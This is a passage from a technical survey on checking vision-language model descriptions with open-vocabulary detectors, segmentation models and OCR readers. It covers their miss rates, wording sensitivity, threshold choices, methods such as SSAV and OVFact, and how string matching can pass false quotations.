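A detector can easily lose the ability to report that an object is absent when it is adapted to a special field. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) describes adapting SAM 3 to find cracks, spalling concrete and water leaks in tunnels. When the adaptation data contained no queries with an empty answer, the model learned to return a detection for every query, and it marked the crack when asked for "car". The remedy was to add queries for the defects each image lacked and for up to three everyday objects, such as "person" or "bicycle", with nothing as the correct answer. Anyone who adapts a detector this way and then uses it as a verifier should check that it can still return nothing.

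Even the original SAM 3 accepts names that suit the scene better than the object. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, edited photographs to create 2,146 test cases for this error, including a suitcase painted with giraffe markings and a teddy bear against a snowy background. SAM 3 correctly marks the teddy bear for "teddy bear", but it also marks the same pixels with high confidence for "polar bear". This error is especially bad for a verifier, because the snow that could lead a VLM to write "polar bear" could also lead SAM 3 to confirm it.

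Claims about one particular object pose a related problem. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) placed a target, such as a soup can, behind increasing numbers of other food items in a simulator that recorded how many of the target's pixels were visible. With three items in front, the target was visible in every scene, and with twelve, it was visible in only 12% of scenes. Grounding DINO's average score stayed at about 0.40 throughout, and it still reported the target in 92% of the most crowded scenes because it put its box on a similar item nearby. OWLv2 (the successor of OWL-ViT) and SAM 3 also lost the target under heavy occlusion. A box on another can is enough to support the claim "there is a can", but not "the can she was holding is still on the table".

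### Objects that the detector misses

The best evidence on false rejection comes from *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), which searched billions of web images for ones that make a VLM report objects that aren't there. It kept an image if, for example, the VLM answered "yes" to "Can you see a dam in this image?" while OWLv2 found no dam with a score above 0.1. To check the detector, the researchers looked at ten random images for each of 380 object names. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and another 7.8% were too ambiguous to call.

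Most of the errors came from a few categories. OWLv2 missed some mountain bikes that were tiny, but it also missed pots and taps in plain view. It did not count vans or trucks as cars, and it failed on cartoon and plush mice and on coloured eggs. Some category names were ambiguous. "Glasses" meant spectacles in the source dataset, but many pictures contained drinking glasses. In a low-resolution aerial view, nobody could tell a barn from a house.

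A detector's miss sometimes reflects a difference in how a word is used rather than a mistake about the picture. Many readers would accept a VLM's description of a parked van as "a car", but if the detector doesn't count vans as cars, the verifier will delete a claim that is close enough to true. Detectors also sometimes accept a looser name than a reader would, and the verifier then keeps a claim the reader would reject.

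The 5.2% is encouraging, but it is the share of OWLv2's rejections that were wrong, in images that Augustin and colleagues had selected to contain very few of the objects. It doesn't measure the share of real objects that OWLv2 misses. The low threshold also suited DASH, because a false acceptance removed only one image from a huge supply, but in a verifier a false acceptance would let a hallucination through.

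Detectors also miss things that stand out to a person. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on 179 photographs of streets, each with one sizeable obstacle. At a threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 obstacles with the query "object" and 79 with "something on the street". The study then used an image generator to add thousands of strange objects to the same streets. Detection depended more on where the object stood than on what it was, and in some scenes the detectors missed the object almost every time. A verifier would search for a specific name, so its miss rates would probably be lower, but the dependence on position would be hard to remove by rewording the query.

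Object size is the most consistent cause of misses. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, measured the scores that three detectors gave to real objects from eight COCO categories. They classed objects with an area below 32 × 32 pixels as small and those of 96 × 96 or more as large.

| Detector | Average score, small objects | Average score, large objects |
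|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.180 | 0.520 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.085 | 0.279 |
| YOLO-World | 0.145 | 0.615 |

A threshold of 0.35 would reject the average small object in all three detectors. Soon and Hsieh offer an explanation based on how a detector describes a region. It averages features over the region's pixels, and each pixel carries some noise. The fewer pixels there are, the less the noise cancels out, and the further the average drifts from the direction that matches the word. They derive the approximation

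s ≈ cos θ · (1 − κ / 2a)

where s is the expected score, a is the object's area in pixels, θ is the angle between word and object without any noise, and κ stands for the amount of noise. The deduction is large for a distant bird and vanishes for a lorry that fills the frame.

Grounding DINO needed a threshold of 0.129 to find half of the small objects, compared with 0.476 for large ones. But lowering the threshold for small boxes hardly improved the balance of precision and recall, even when the best threshold was chosen using the correct answers, because right and wrong small boxes had such similar scores. Soon and Hsieh also tried raising the scores of small boxes by a formula. This brought more small objects into the top ten boxes (recall rose from 0.347 to 0.415), but it also brought in more false boxes, and overall AP fell from 0.500 to 0.476.

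### One object, several scores

*LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) measured how much the wording of a query can change a detector's result. In one photograph, OWL-ViT returns the same box around a person at a food truck for the queries "person" and "human", but the scores are 0.199 and 0.087, so a threshold of 0.10 accepts only the first.

Each of 30 COCO and 30 LVIS categories had several equivalent queries, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle", and AP was computed for each wording on images that contain the object. The gap is the difference in AP between a category's best and worst wordings, averaged over the categories. All figures are on a scale where 100 is perfect.

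| Detector | Average AP, COCO | Gap, COCO | Gap, LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 75.2 | 23.4 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| YOLO-World v2 | 75.8 | 6.6 | 13.0 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World have almost the same average on COCO, but Grounding DINO's results depend far more on how a category is worded. Its worst-affected COCO categories include "car" and "person", so rare nouns don't explain the problem. The gap between the best and worst wordings grows with the number of wordings compared. With two random wordings per category, it shrinks to 9.5 points for Grounding DINO on COCO and 1.9 for OWLv2. A program that queries the detector with whatever noun the VLM wrote is exposed to differences of this size.

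Wording also affects whether a detector reports an object that is absent. In a small trial of OWL-ViT on 100 photographs, Thakur and Singhal used several wordings for each absent category, with a threshold of 0.10. In 176 of 2,799 cases (about 6%), some wordings produced a box and others did not.

Vague words lower a detector's score even when they are correct. Soon and Hsieh kept the image and the object fixed and changed Grounding DINO's query from "a dog" through "a pet" and "an animal" to "an object". Over eight categories, the average score fell from 0.403 for the most specific query to 0.194 for the vaguest. A VLM that writes "an animal" when the species is unclear is less likely to be wrong than one that writes "a dog". But if the animal is a dog, the vaguer claim is more likely to fail the check.

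No single threshold fits all detectors. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) tested detectors on farm images and found that the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall was 0.41 for SAM 3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO-World and 0.10 for OWLv2. The same object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. A threshold published for one detector therefore doesn't carry over to another, and may not carry over to different queries.

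The scores can be corrected if labelled images are available. *TAG* (2026) kept SAM 3's masks and changed only its presence scores, in one case by learning a scale and an offset for each category. These corrections helped, but adapting how the text steers the segmentation gave a further 7.3 points on the same benchmark. A per-category correction also needs a list of categories in advance, and a VLM may name objects that are not on it.

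### What a rejection is worth

The harm these errors do depends on how often the VLM is wrong, as the tests of Woodpecker on newer VLMs suggested. Suppose a VLM mentions 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hallucinated, and the detector misses 15% of real objects and accepts 10% of absent ones.

- Of the 100 hallucinated objects, it rejects 90 and accepts 10.
- Of the 900 real objects, it rejects 135 and accepts 765.

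The detector rejects 225 mentions, and only 90 of them, or 40%, are hallucinated. The corrected text is much cleaner, with 10 hallucinations among 775 remaining mentions instead of 100 among 1,000. But the verifier has deleted more true statements than false ones to get there. In general, the share of rejections that are correct is

h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)m]

where h is the share of mentions that are hallucinated, a is the rate of false acceptance and m is the rate of false rejection. With a VLM that hallucinates only 3% of its objects, the same detector is right in just 16% of its rejections. The formula also explains why Augustin and colleagues could trust OWLv2. With the error rates of this example, only 5% of rejections would be wrong if about three quarters of the claims were false, and their search was designed to collect false claims.

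A common way to avoid rejecting real objects is to reject a mention only if two detectors both fail to find the object. SENTINEL, a method for training VLMs, also relies on agreement between two detectors. If both have the error rates above and their errors are independent, they jointly reject 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 hallucinated objects and 0.15 × 0.15 × 900 ≈ 20 real ones, so about 80% of rejections are correct. However, they miss 19 hallucinations, while a single detector misses 10. For the VLM with 3% hallucinations, the share of correct rejections rises from 16% to 53%.

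The 80% figure assumes that the two detectors miss objects independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. All three detectors in Soon and Hsieh's test gave lower scores to smaller objects, so if one detector misses a distant bird, the other often will too. All three in He's test lost the target when other things hid it. Two detectors that both apply "car" too narrowly will both reject the van. Thakur and Singhal found that "traffic light", "stepladder" and "radio receiver" were sensitive to wording in more than one detector, which suggests that some concepts are simply difficult. If the second detector misses half of the real objects that the first one missed, instead of 15%, the pair wrongly rejects about 68 real objects instead of 20, and the share of rejections that are correct drops from 80% to about 54%.

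Pairing detectors of different types should help, since much of Thakur and Singhal's list of difficult categories differed between detectors. Two early-fusion detectors would probably be a poor pair, because both would tend to accept absent objects for the same reason. This would not cause real objects to be rejected, but it would let more hallucinations through.

A detector is also more likely to make at least one error when an image contains more objects. *VIGIL* (2026) uses SAM 3 as the first stage of a system that checks AI-generated pictures of products in new settings. When SAM 3's boxes were compared with hand-drawn ones on 100 images, 52 images counted as correct, meaning that every box had the right position and label, and 45 counted as incorrect. A detector that handles each object correctly 90% of the time would get every object right in only 53% of images with six objects. The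 53% is the relevant figure for an application that needs the whole description to be right.

### Four wordings and one place

Instead of adding a second detector, one can query the same detector several times with different wordings and check whether the results agree. Ren and colleagues do this in SSAV (Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification). They argue that a real object should get a decent score whatever the wording, and that its boxes should stay in the same place. Boxes from a chance match with background texture are more likely to move around.

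For each object c that the VLM mentions, SSAV sends OWL-ViT four separate queries: "c", "a photo of c", "an image containing c" and "c in the scene". It then combines the highest-scoring boxes from each query.

1. The semantic score S_sem is the average of the four top scores.
2. The program draws a graph with four points, one for the top box of each query, and connects two points if their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5. It then takes the largest connected group.
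3. Persistence ρ is the share of the four queries that belong to this group.
4. Overlap u is the average IoU over all pairs of boxes in the group. If the group has only one box, u is set at 1/4.
5. Dominance d compares the best box of a query with the runner-up. With the odds of a score s defined as s/(1 − s), d is the odds of the best box divided by the sum of both odds. It is 0.5 if the two are equal and approaches 1 if the best box is far ahead. For scores of 0.58 and 0.21, it is 0.84. The program averages d over the group.

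The spatial score and the final score are

S_spa = ρ · u · d

S = √(S_sem · S_spa)

If the average top score is 0.40, three of the four boxes fall in one group (ρ = 0.75), the overlap u is 0.8 and the dominance is 0.7, then S_spa = 0.42 and S = √(0.40 × 0.42) ≈ 0.41. If the four boxes instead land in four different places, ρ and u both drop to 0.25, S_spa to 0.044 and S to 0.13, although the average top score is still 0.40. A single query with a threshold could not distinguish these two cases.

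The last formula is a geometric mean, which stays low if either part is low. With an arithmetic mean, a high score could make up for scattered boxes. Ren and colleagues compared the two on 1,531 object claims from captions. A random real object received a higher S than a random hallucinated one 84.6% of the time with the geometric mean and 81.2% with the arithmetic mean. Taking the smaller of the two parts worked just as well as the geometric mean, and changing the IoU requirement between 0.3 and 0.7 made almost no difference.

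In captions, SSAV deletes the phrase if S is below a threshold. For yes/no questions, it adjusts the VLM's own answer:

new margin = (yes − no) + λ(S − τ)

Here "yes" and "no" are the VLM's raw scores for the two words, τ is the level of S that counts as neutral, and λ is the weight of the detector's evidence. The answer is "yes" if the result is zero or more. A strong preference in the VLM's scores can therefore override weak evidence from the detector, which Woodpecker's design did not allow.

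On 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5, SSAV lowered the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object (CHAIRₛ) from 49.40% to 32.80%, and the share of hallucinated mentions (CHAIRᵢ) from 13.82% to 8.22%. Deleting the same number of mentions at random lowered CHAIRₛ to 43.40%, so about 6 of the 16.6 points come from shortening the captions and the rest from the detector.

The captions contained 1,569 object claims, of which 373 were clearly hallucinated and 38 were ambiguous. SSAV rejected 464 claims. Even a perfect selection of that size would have included at least 53 real objects, and SSAV's selection was much less accurate than that. As in the worked example above, the check makes the text cleaner but also removes many true statements.

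The ablations, in which Ren and colleagues removed parts of the method, give the box graph a modest role. Averaging the four scores without any check on position already brought CHAIRₛ down to 33.00%, and the graph alone reached 32.80%, the same as both together. The combination helped only on CHAIRᵢ, with 8.22% against 8.82% and 8.84%. On the hardest yes/no questions, those with adversarial absent objects from a dataset called GQA, the picture is a little better:

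| Evidence added to LLaVA-1.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.73% |
| Top score from one query | 80.20% |
| Average over four wordings | 80.47% |
| Box graph only | 81.23% |
| Full SSAV | 81.97% |

One plain query provides more than half of SSAV's gain. Thakur and Singhal's results may explain why the other three queries add so little. OWL-ViT's output changed most with synonyms and plurals, and much less with templates such as "a photo of". SSAV varies only the template, so a VLM that writes "human" still gets four queries containing "human". The same four queries could make detection worse with Grounding DINO, since "a photo of" cut its AP on LVIS from 62 to 35.

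On POPE questions about random absent objects, SSAV lowered LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy over three datasets from 90.33% to 88.54%. It raised accuracy by 1.81 points for popular absent objects and by 3.17 for adversarial ones. The base rate again explains the difference, since the VLM seldom invents a random object and SSAV therefore has few errors to correct. The weight λ controls the balance between correcting errors and introducing them. On the GQA questions, a weight of 2 corrected 240 errors and introduced 109. The model recognised 85% of the objects that were present at a weight of 2, but only 72% at a weight of 5.

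The scoring method itself lowers the scores of some real objects. If a photograph shows two similar dogs, two of the queries might pick one dog and two the other. Persistence is then 0.5 and dominance about 0.5, and with an overlap of 0.9 the final score is 0.30 instead of 0.41, although there is more evidence of a dog than before. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem for repeated, small and half-hidden objects. Four detector calls per claim added only 0.37 seconds per image to the 2.36 seconds that LLaVA needed to write the caption.

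### Claims that something is absent

A VLM also makes statements such as "there is no dog in the picture", sometimes in answer to a direct question. To check one, the program queries the detector for a dog and passes the claim if it finds none. A missed dog then leads to a false acceptance and a phantom box to a false rejection, the reverse of what happens when the VLM claims that an object is present. An early-fusion detector without attention sinks would reject true claims of absence all the time.

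Suppose a VLM makes 1,000 claims that an object is absent, and 40 are wrong. With the error rates used above, the detector finds 34 of the 40 overlooked objects, but it also draws boxes in 96 of the 960 cases where the object is absent. Only 34 of its 130 detections, about a quarter, are therefore correct. The real fraction is probably lower, because objects that a VLM overlooks tend to be small or half hidden, and detectors tend to miss those too.

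*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) measured how well SAM 3 can be used to tell that an object is absent. A household robot has 100 to 1,000 pictures of an apartment and must find a named object or report that there is none. The tests covered eight apartments with 100 queries each, 30% of them for absent objects. Specificity is the share of queries for absent objects in which the system correctly reports nothing.

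| Method | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads captions of the five best-matching pictures | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 searches every picture | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| SAM 3 searches the five pictures with the best-matching captions | 92.5% | 63.8% |

The language model alone almost never concluded that an object was missing. It could infer dish soap from captions that mentioned a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner. SAM 3 did much better, and it did best with fewer pictures to search, since each extra picture is another chance for a false box.

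The 67.6% therefore understates how well SAM 3 would do on a single photograph. If false boxes occurred independently, a specificity of 67.6% over 100 to 1,000 pictures would mean a false acceptance in fewer than 0.4% of pictures, and 92.5% over five pictures would mean about 1.5%. These figures are rough, because neighbouring frames of one room are not independent. The rate is probably higher on the five selected pictures because their captions already resembled the query. An object that a VLM invents also tends to suit its scene, so 1.5% is the better guide for a verifier.

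When SAM 3 searched every picture, it found 92% of the objects named by a short noun but far fewer when the query was a description such as "backpack by the couch". If it were used to check claims of absence, it would therefore too readily accept "there is no backpack by the couch".

General claims of absence have the same weakness. Scores drop for general words, so if a program checks "there are no vehicles in the street" by querying "vehicle", an empty result proves little. It is safer to query "car", "van", "lorry", "bus" and "bicycle" one by one and reject the claim if any of them is detected. That catches the van that OWLv2 doesn't count as a car. Each added query could also produce a phantom box, so the list can't grow indefinitely. Some claims of absence, such as "the table is empty", don't specify an object to search for.

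## What do segmentation models and text readers add?

A detector can only test claims about things it can put a box around. VLM descriptions also include claims about surfaces such as water and sky, and quotations from signs, labels and documents. Segmentation models can check the claims about surfaces, and text readers can check the quotations.

### Why detectors miss the sky

Vision researchers distinguish "things", which have an outline and can be counted, from "stuff" such as water or concrete, which has no fixed shape. Detectors learn mostly from boxes people have drawn around things. COCO and LVIS have no sky category, and a box around the sky in a street photograph would also contain roofs and treetops. A segmentation model avoids this problem by marking individual pixels.

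The gap is wider in long captions, which describe the surroundings as well as the main objects. Google DeepMind's *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks each caption with both the detector OWLv2 and OpenSeg, a segmentation model that matches regions of an image to words. It counts an object or surface as real if either tool finds it.

### How OVFact scores a caption

OVFact needs no human labels. First, the language model Gemma 2 lists everything visible that the caption mentions, together with its adjectives, and leaves out words such as "atmosphere". The program then queries both tools for each item on the list. The first part of the score is

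precision = items that at least one tool finds ÷ all items in the caption

This is the counterpart of CHAIRᵢ, with tools in place of the COCO labels and real objects counted instead of absent ones. Precision alone would favour short, cautious captions, so the second part measures how much of the image the caption covers. The program queries the tools for 2,792 common concepts and keeps those they find as a reference list. (If a reliable human-written caption exists, the list can come from that instead.) For each reference r, it looks for the most similar item c in the caption:

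recall = average over all r of [ the highest cos(r, c) among the caption's items ]

Here cos compares the vectors that a text encoder produces for the two phrases. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a VLM writes "A brown dog lies on wet sand under a cloudy sky, next to a red umbrella", and the photograph contains a ball but no umbrella. OWLv2 finds the dog, OpenSeg finds the sand and the sky, and neither finds an umbrella, so precision is 3/4. With OWLv2 alone it would be 1/4, although only one of the four items is false. If the reference list is dog, sand, sky and ball, and their best similarities to nouns in the caption are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.77. The ball counts as 0.5 although the caption never mentions it, because the similarity between two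 unrelated nouns is rarely close to zero.

Because OWL-ViT is a late-interaction detector, the long list of concepts adds almost no processing time. On one graphics card, a single query took 7.35 milliseconds and 2,792 queries took 7.58.

### What the either-tool rule gains

Wysoczańska and colleagues marked the objects and surfaces in 100 human-written captions from each of two datasets, DOCCI and Localized Narratives, and counted how many the tools found. DOCCI's captions are detailed and about three times as long as those in Localized Narratives.

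| Tools | DOCCI | Localized Narratives |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 or OpenSeg | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| OWLv2 alone | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| OpenSeg alone | 0.46 | 0.67 |

By subtraction, only OpenSeg found 10% of the items on DOCCI, only OWLv2 found 26%, both found 36%, and neither found the remaining 28%. On Localized Narratives, only OpenSeg found 15% of the items, and only OWLv2 found 12%.

Wysoczańska and colleagues call these figures specificity, but every item in the test was in the image. The figures therefore show how often items were wrongly rejected, but not how many absent items the either-tool rule would accept. A tool that accepted everything would score 1.00, and adding a second tool under the either-tool rule can never lower the score.

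Suppose again that a VLM mentions 1,000 items, of which 100 are hallucinated, and that each tool accepts 10% of absent items. With the DOCCI figures, OWLv2 alone rejects 90 hallucinations and 342 real items. If the two tools' errors are independent, the pair accepts 19% of absent items and rejects 81 hallucinations and 252 real items. Using both tools therefore keeps 90 more real items but also 9 more hallucinations, and the share of rejections that are correct rises only from 21% to 24%. The items that a VLM mentions are probably easier to find than the fine details in DOCCI, so both shares should be higher in practice.

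Segmentation models can return a mask when they should return none, an error that this test leaves out. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) tests vision-language models that output masks by pairing each image with a changed version for which the model should return no mask. The models often return one anyway, and changing the image exposes this more often than changing the query. Training on such pairs reduced hallucinated masks by 30%.

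### Agreement with people

The best evidence that OVFact also catches false items comes from a comparison with human judgments. Annotators looked at an image and two captions from different VLMs and chose the one with fewer errors, or neither. Wysoczańska and colleagues found that OVFact's precision favoured the same caption in 72.1% of cases, and that its recall matched people's judgments of descriptiveness in 80.7%.

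ALOHa, an earlier measure, agreed with people on precision in only 48.6% of cases, even though it had human-written captions for reference. It pairs each item in the caption with a different item in a reference list, so if the list is incomplete, it pairs unrelated items. In one example, it paired "sunglasses" with "cell phone".

OVFact's agreement rates for the six pairs of VLMs range from 50.0% to 90.9%. The lowest were for GPT-4V against InstructBLIP (50.0%) and GPT-4V against PaLI-5B (53.8%). All six rates are consistent with samples of 9 to 17 comparisons, which suggests about 72 comparisons in all. That is enough to show a difference from ALOHa, but each pair has too few to judge OVFact on that pair alone.

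### Choosing training data with the score

Because OVFact needs no labels, it can rank captions another model has written. ShareGPT4V is a set of about 100,000 long captions by GPT-4V, some of which mention things that are not in the images. Wysoczańska and colleagues ranked these captions by F1 and trained PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on only the top-ranked ones.

The model trained on the best 40% of the captions had precision 3 points higher on DOCCI than the one trained on the full set, and almost the same recall. When captions were ranked by precision alone, recall fell as the training set shrank. Choosing captions by ALOHa score or by how predictable the text was to the model did no better than choosing at random.

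The gain in precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same tools selected the training data and scored the test. A model that learned to mention only what OWLv2 and OpenSeg can find would improve in the same way. Two other checks are more independent. CHAIR scores on COCO improved, with recall equal or higher. In 68.2% of comparisons, people preferred captions from a model trained on the top fifth of the data over captions from a model trained on all of it.

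As in the DASH search, an imperfect verifier does little harm here, because a large collection loses only one good caption when the verifier misses a real object.

### A single model for things and stuff

SAM 3 is newer than OVFact's tools and handles both kinds of claim. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) ran it on images that all contained the thing in the query and counted how often it returned a mask scoring at least 0.5. The median rate was 99% for the names of objects, parts and surfaces, and 91% for shadows, glass and mirrors. It was 2% for queries about how something relates to its surroundings, such as "camouflaged object", and 0% for "edges" and "skeleton".

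The presence score causes most of these rejections. SAM 3 has one output that marks each matching object separately and another that marks all matching pixels together. On photographs of camouflaged animals, the first output accepted the prompt "camouflaged object" in 2% of images, and its masks had an average overlap (IoU) with the animals of 0.010. Wu, Liu and Zhen set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else. The overlap rose to 0.469, about the same as for the second output, so SAM 3 had found the animals but its presence score had blocked the answer.

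Wording can also affect whether a segmentation model accepts a query. In one set of photographs, SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93% of images and "see-through object" in 1%, although the pixel maps for the two queries were almost equally good. It accepted the names of camouflaged animals in 67% of images, but "camouflaged animal" in only 6%. The plain noun did better in all 18 pairs of wordings that Wu, Liu and Zhen tried.

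A verifier should therefore turn a description into a plain noun before querying SAM 3, and treat the rejection of a descriptive phrase as weak evidence. Wu, Liu and Zhen addressed the problem by training a separate presence component on images that people had confirmed to lack the concept. Setting the presence score to 1 for every query would not work, because SAM 3 could then no longer mark anything as absent.

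### How a text reader checks a quotation

An OCR system first finds the text and then reads it. In *PP-OCRv6*, a network estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to text, and the program outlines the connected areas and cuts them out. It then resizes each piece to a height of 48 pixels and reads it from one end to the other. At each step along the line, a second network outputs a character or a "blank", shown here as a dash. The program merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so "EE–X–I–TT" becomes "EXIT". This method is called CTC decoding. The alternative, autoregressive decoding, produces one character at a time and takes the earlier characters into account, as a language model does.

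Suppose a VLM claims that the sign above a door reads "EXIT 24". The checker has to

1. take the quoted string out of the claim,
2. run the reader on the image and collect all strings with their positions,
3. join neighbouring strings, since "EXIT" and "24" may be on separate lines,
4. compare the quoted string with each candidate and keep the best match,
5. check that the match is in the right place, for example inside the box that a detector draws around the sign.

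Without the last step, the word "OPEN" on a poster across the street could confirm a claim about the shop door.

### Almost right and still false

The usual way to compare two strings is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string makes short and long strings comparable:

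similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

"EXIT 24" and "EXIT 21" have seven characters each, counting the space, and differ in one. Their similarity is 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. A checker with a threshold of 0.8 would pass the claim, and a driver who trusted it would take the wrong exit. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the reader also makes mistakes:

| Claim | Real text | Reader's output | Similarity of claim and output | Is the claim true? |
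|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT 24 | EXIT 21 | EXIT 21 | 0.86 | No |
| EXIT 24 | EXIT 24 | EXIT Z4 | 0.86 | Yes |
| OPEN | OPEN 9–5 | OPEN 9–5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Trains to Cambridge depart from platform 9 | The same, with platform 4 | The same, with platform 4 | 0.98 | No |

The first two rows have the same score and opposite answers, so no threshold can separate them. The last row scores highest, although it would send a passenger to the wrong platform, because one wrong character lowers the score less in a longer text.

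Exact match is necessary wherever one character changes the meaning, as in numbers, prices, dates, doses, product codes and people's names. Short words can matter too, since adding "NOT" and a space changes the meaning with only four characters. Small differences are acceptable in ordinary words, because "EX1T" is almost certainly a misreading of "EXIT". A sensible rule is to split the string, require an exact match for digits and names, and allow small differences elsewhere. For the third row, the checker should look for the claimed string inside the longer one, but then "OPEN" would also match "NOT OPEN".

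Requiring an exact match turns each misreading into a false rejection. In Baidu's tests, the medium version of PP-OCRv6 read 94.1% of printed English correctly, so an exact comparison would reject about 6% of true quotations. Its accuracy was only 64.9% on easily confused characters. When the strings differ by one such character, the safest verdict is "unclear", and a person or a model judge can look at the enlarged crop.

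On historical documents, a system can have a low average error rate and still make serious mistakes. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) compared 17 systems on 175 documents from the time of the Uruguayan dictatorship, scanned from microfilm. The best VLM, Qwen 3.6 with reasoning switched on, had a median character error rate (CER, the edit distance divided by the length of the correct text) of 1.72%. But the VLMs sometimes replaced a name with another person's name, or one country with another, mostly where the original was clearly legible. Such changes barely affect CER, but they may be the most important errors in an archive that people use to establish what happened to victims. The paper proposes marking names, dates and identifiers in the correct text and scoring them separately, which is close to the split rule above.

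### What text readers get wrong

Text readers make errors on curved text, such as the lettering on a round sign or an arched banner, and on tightly packed lines that overlap at different angles, because such text is harder to find and read. To handle it, *MEVL-STP* (2026) uses segmentation to find the text and a VLM to read it, and scored 85.86% on a standard set of photographs with curved text. *Advancing WordArt-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* (2026) concludes that decorative lettering also still challenges both OCR systems and VLMs.

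Small text is easy to miss. When Baidu's team shrank test images to about a third of their width and height, PP-OCRv6's score for finding text fell from 89.7% to 76.3%. A small change in how the system outlines text can also change the string it reads, which is what the checker compares. When the team cropped the same text with wider and narrower margins, the reading stayed the same in only 75% of cases.

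Accuracy also depends on the writing system. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (2025) found that DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM specialised in reading, did well on horizontal Japanese text but poorly on vertical text. PaddleOCR-VL, another specialised VLM, lost much less accuracy on vertical text. For old Arabic books, the choice of tool can matter more than whether it is a text reader or a VLM. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) measured a median character error rate of 3.1% for Kraken, a text reader trained on similar books, and 24.6% for Tesseract, a general-purpose text reader. The five VLMs fell between 10.5% and 20.8%.

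Plausible wrong guesses are the errors that matter most in a text reader used as a verifier. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (Zhang, 2026) sorted the images of six standard benchmarks by how rare the word was and how unusual its letter sequences were. Nine dedicated English text readers were 10 to 18 points less accurate on rare words with unusual sequences than on words in the middle of both scales. Many errors turned an odd spelling into a familiar word, such as reading the misspelling "VEICHLES" on a sign as "VEHICLES", or "Reking" as "Relishing".

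The reader's confidence doesn't help identify these errors. PARSeq, one of the most accurate readers in the test, was on average 93% confident in its wrong answers for the rare words, compared with 89% for its wrong answers in the middle group. Making a reader more than six times larger didn't help. Only changing the decoding method had a clear effect. SVTRv2, which uses CTC, was 2.5 points more accurate on the rare words than the autoregressive PARSeq, because CTC reduces the influence of one character on the next. It was still 10.5 points less accurate on the rare words than on the middle group.

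This affects existing checkers such as the UniHD system of Chen and colleagues, whose text tool, MAERec, was right on 98.2% of the middle group and 86.3% of the rare words in Zhang's test. If a VLM silently corrects "VEICHLES" and the text reader makes the same correction, the checker accepts the false quotation. Text readers for Japanese and Arabic more often returned an empty or shortened string, which would make the checker reject a correct quotation instead.

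### Dedicated readers against VLMs

It is tempting to assume that a text reader is always the better judge of text, but the evidence is mixed. Baidu's comparison gives these shares of text samples read correctly, in percent:

| Kind of text | PP-OCRv6 medium | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed English | 94.1 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| General scenes | 87.5 | 67.7 | 74.6 | 82.5 |
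| Japanese | 90.5 | 58.6 | 67.2 | 66.2 |
| Decorative | 71.2 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 69.6 |
| Handwritten English | 67.8 | 56.9 | 73.0 | 73.2 |

The small reader does better on everything except handwritten English. Its lead is even larger at locating text, where it scored 86.2% and the best VLM scored 46.8%. On a separate test for text that is not in the image, it was right 93.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 78.0%.

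All of these tests are Baidu's own. The *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test on 900 images of nine kinds, in which the developers' own specialised VLM clearly beat the traditional systems, including Baidu's. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) also describes the results of earlier comparisons as mixed.

Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of text. VLMs do better when the image is bad and the language is predictable, as with the Uruguayan documents, where the median word error rate was 5.0% for the best VLM and 22.4% for the best traditional reader. Dedicated readers do better when the image is clear and the text is unexpected.

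Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* They took pages of ordinary web text, changed about 5% of the characters (for example "standard" to "sdanartd"), printed the result clearly and had 15 systems copy it. On English pages with scrambled words, the word error rate rose by less than 0.2 points for the traditional readers Tesseract and docTR, by 1.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and by 6.9 points for InternVL3.5-4B. Restoring the original word accounted for none of the traditional readers' errors on the scrambled words, 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 59% of those made by the specialised VLM olmOCR-2.

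Gemini-3-Flash was an exception and copied the scrambled text as faithfully as the traditional readers, so not all VLMs rewrite what they read. In a closer study, Qwen3-VL-4B restored up to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters but none with eight or more. This matters for signs and labels, which consist largely of short words.

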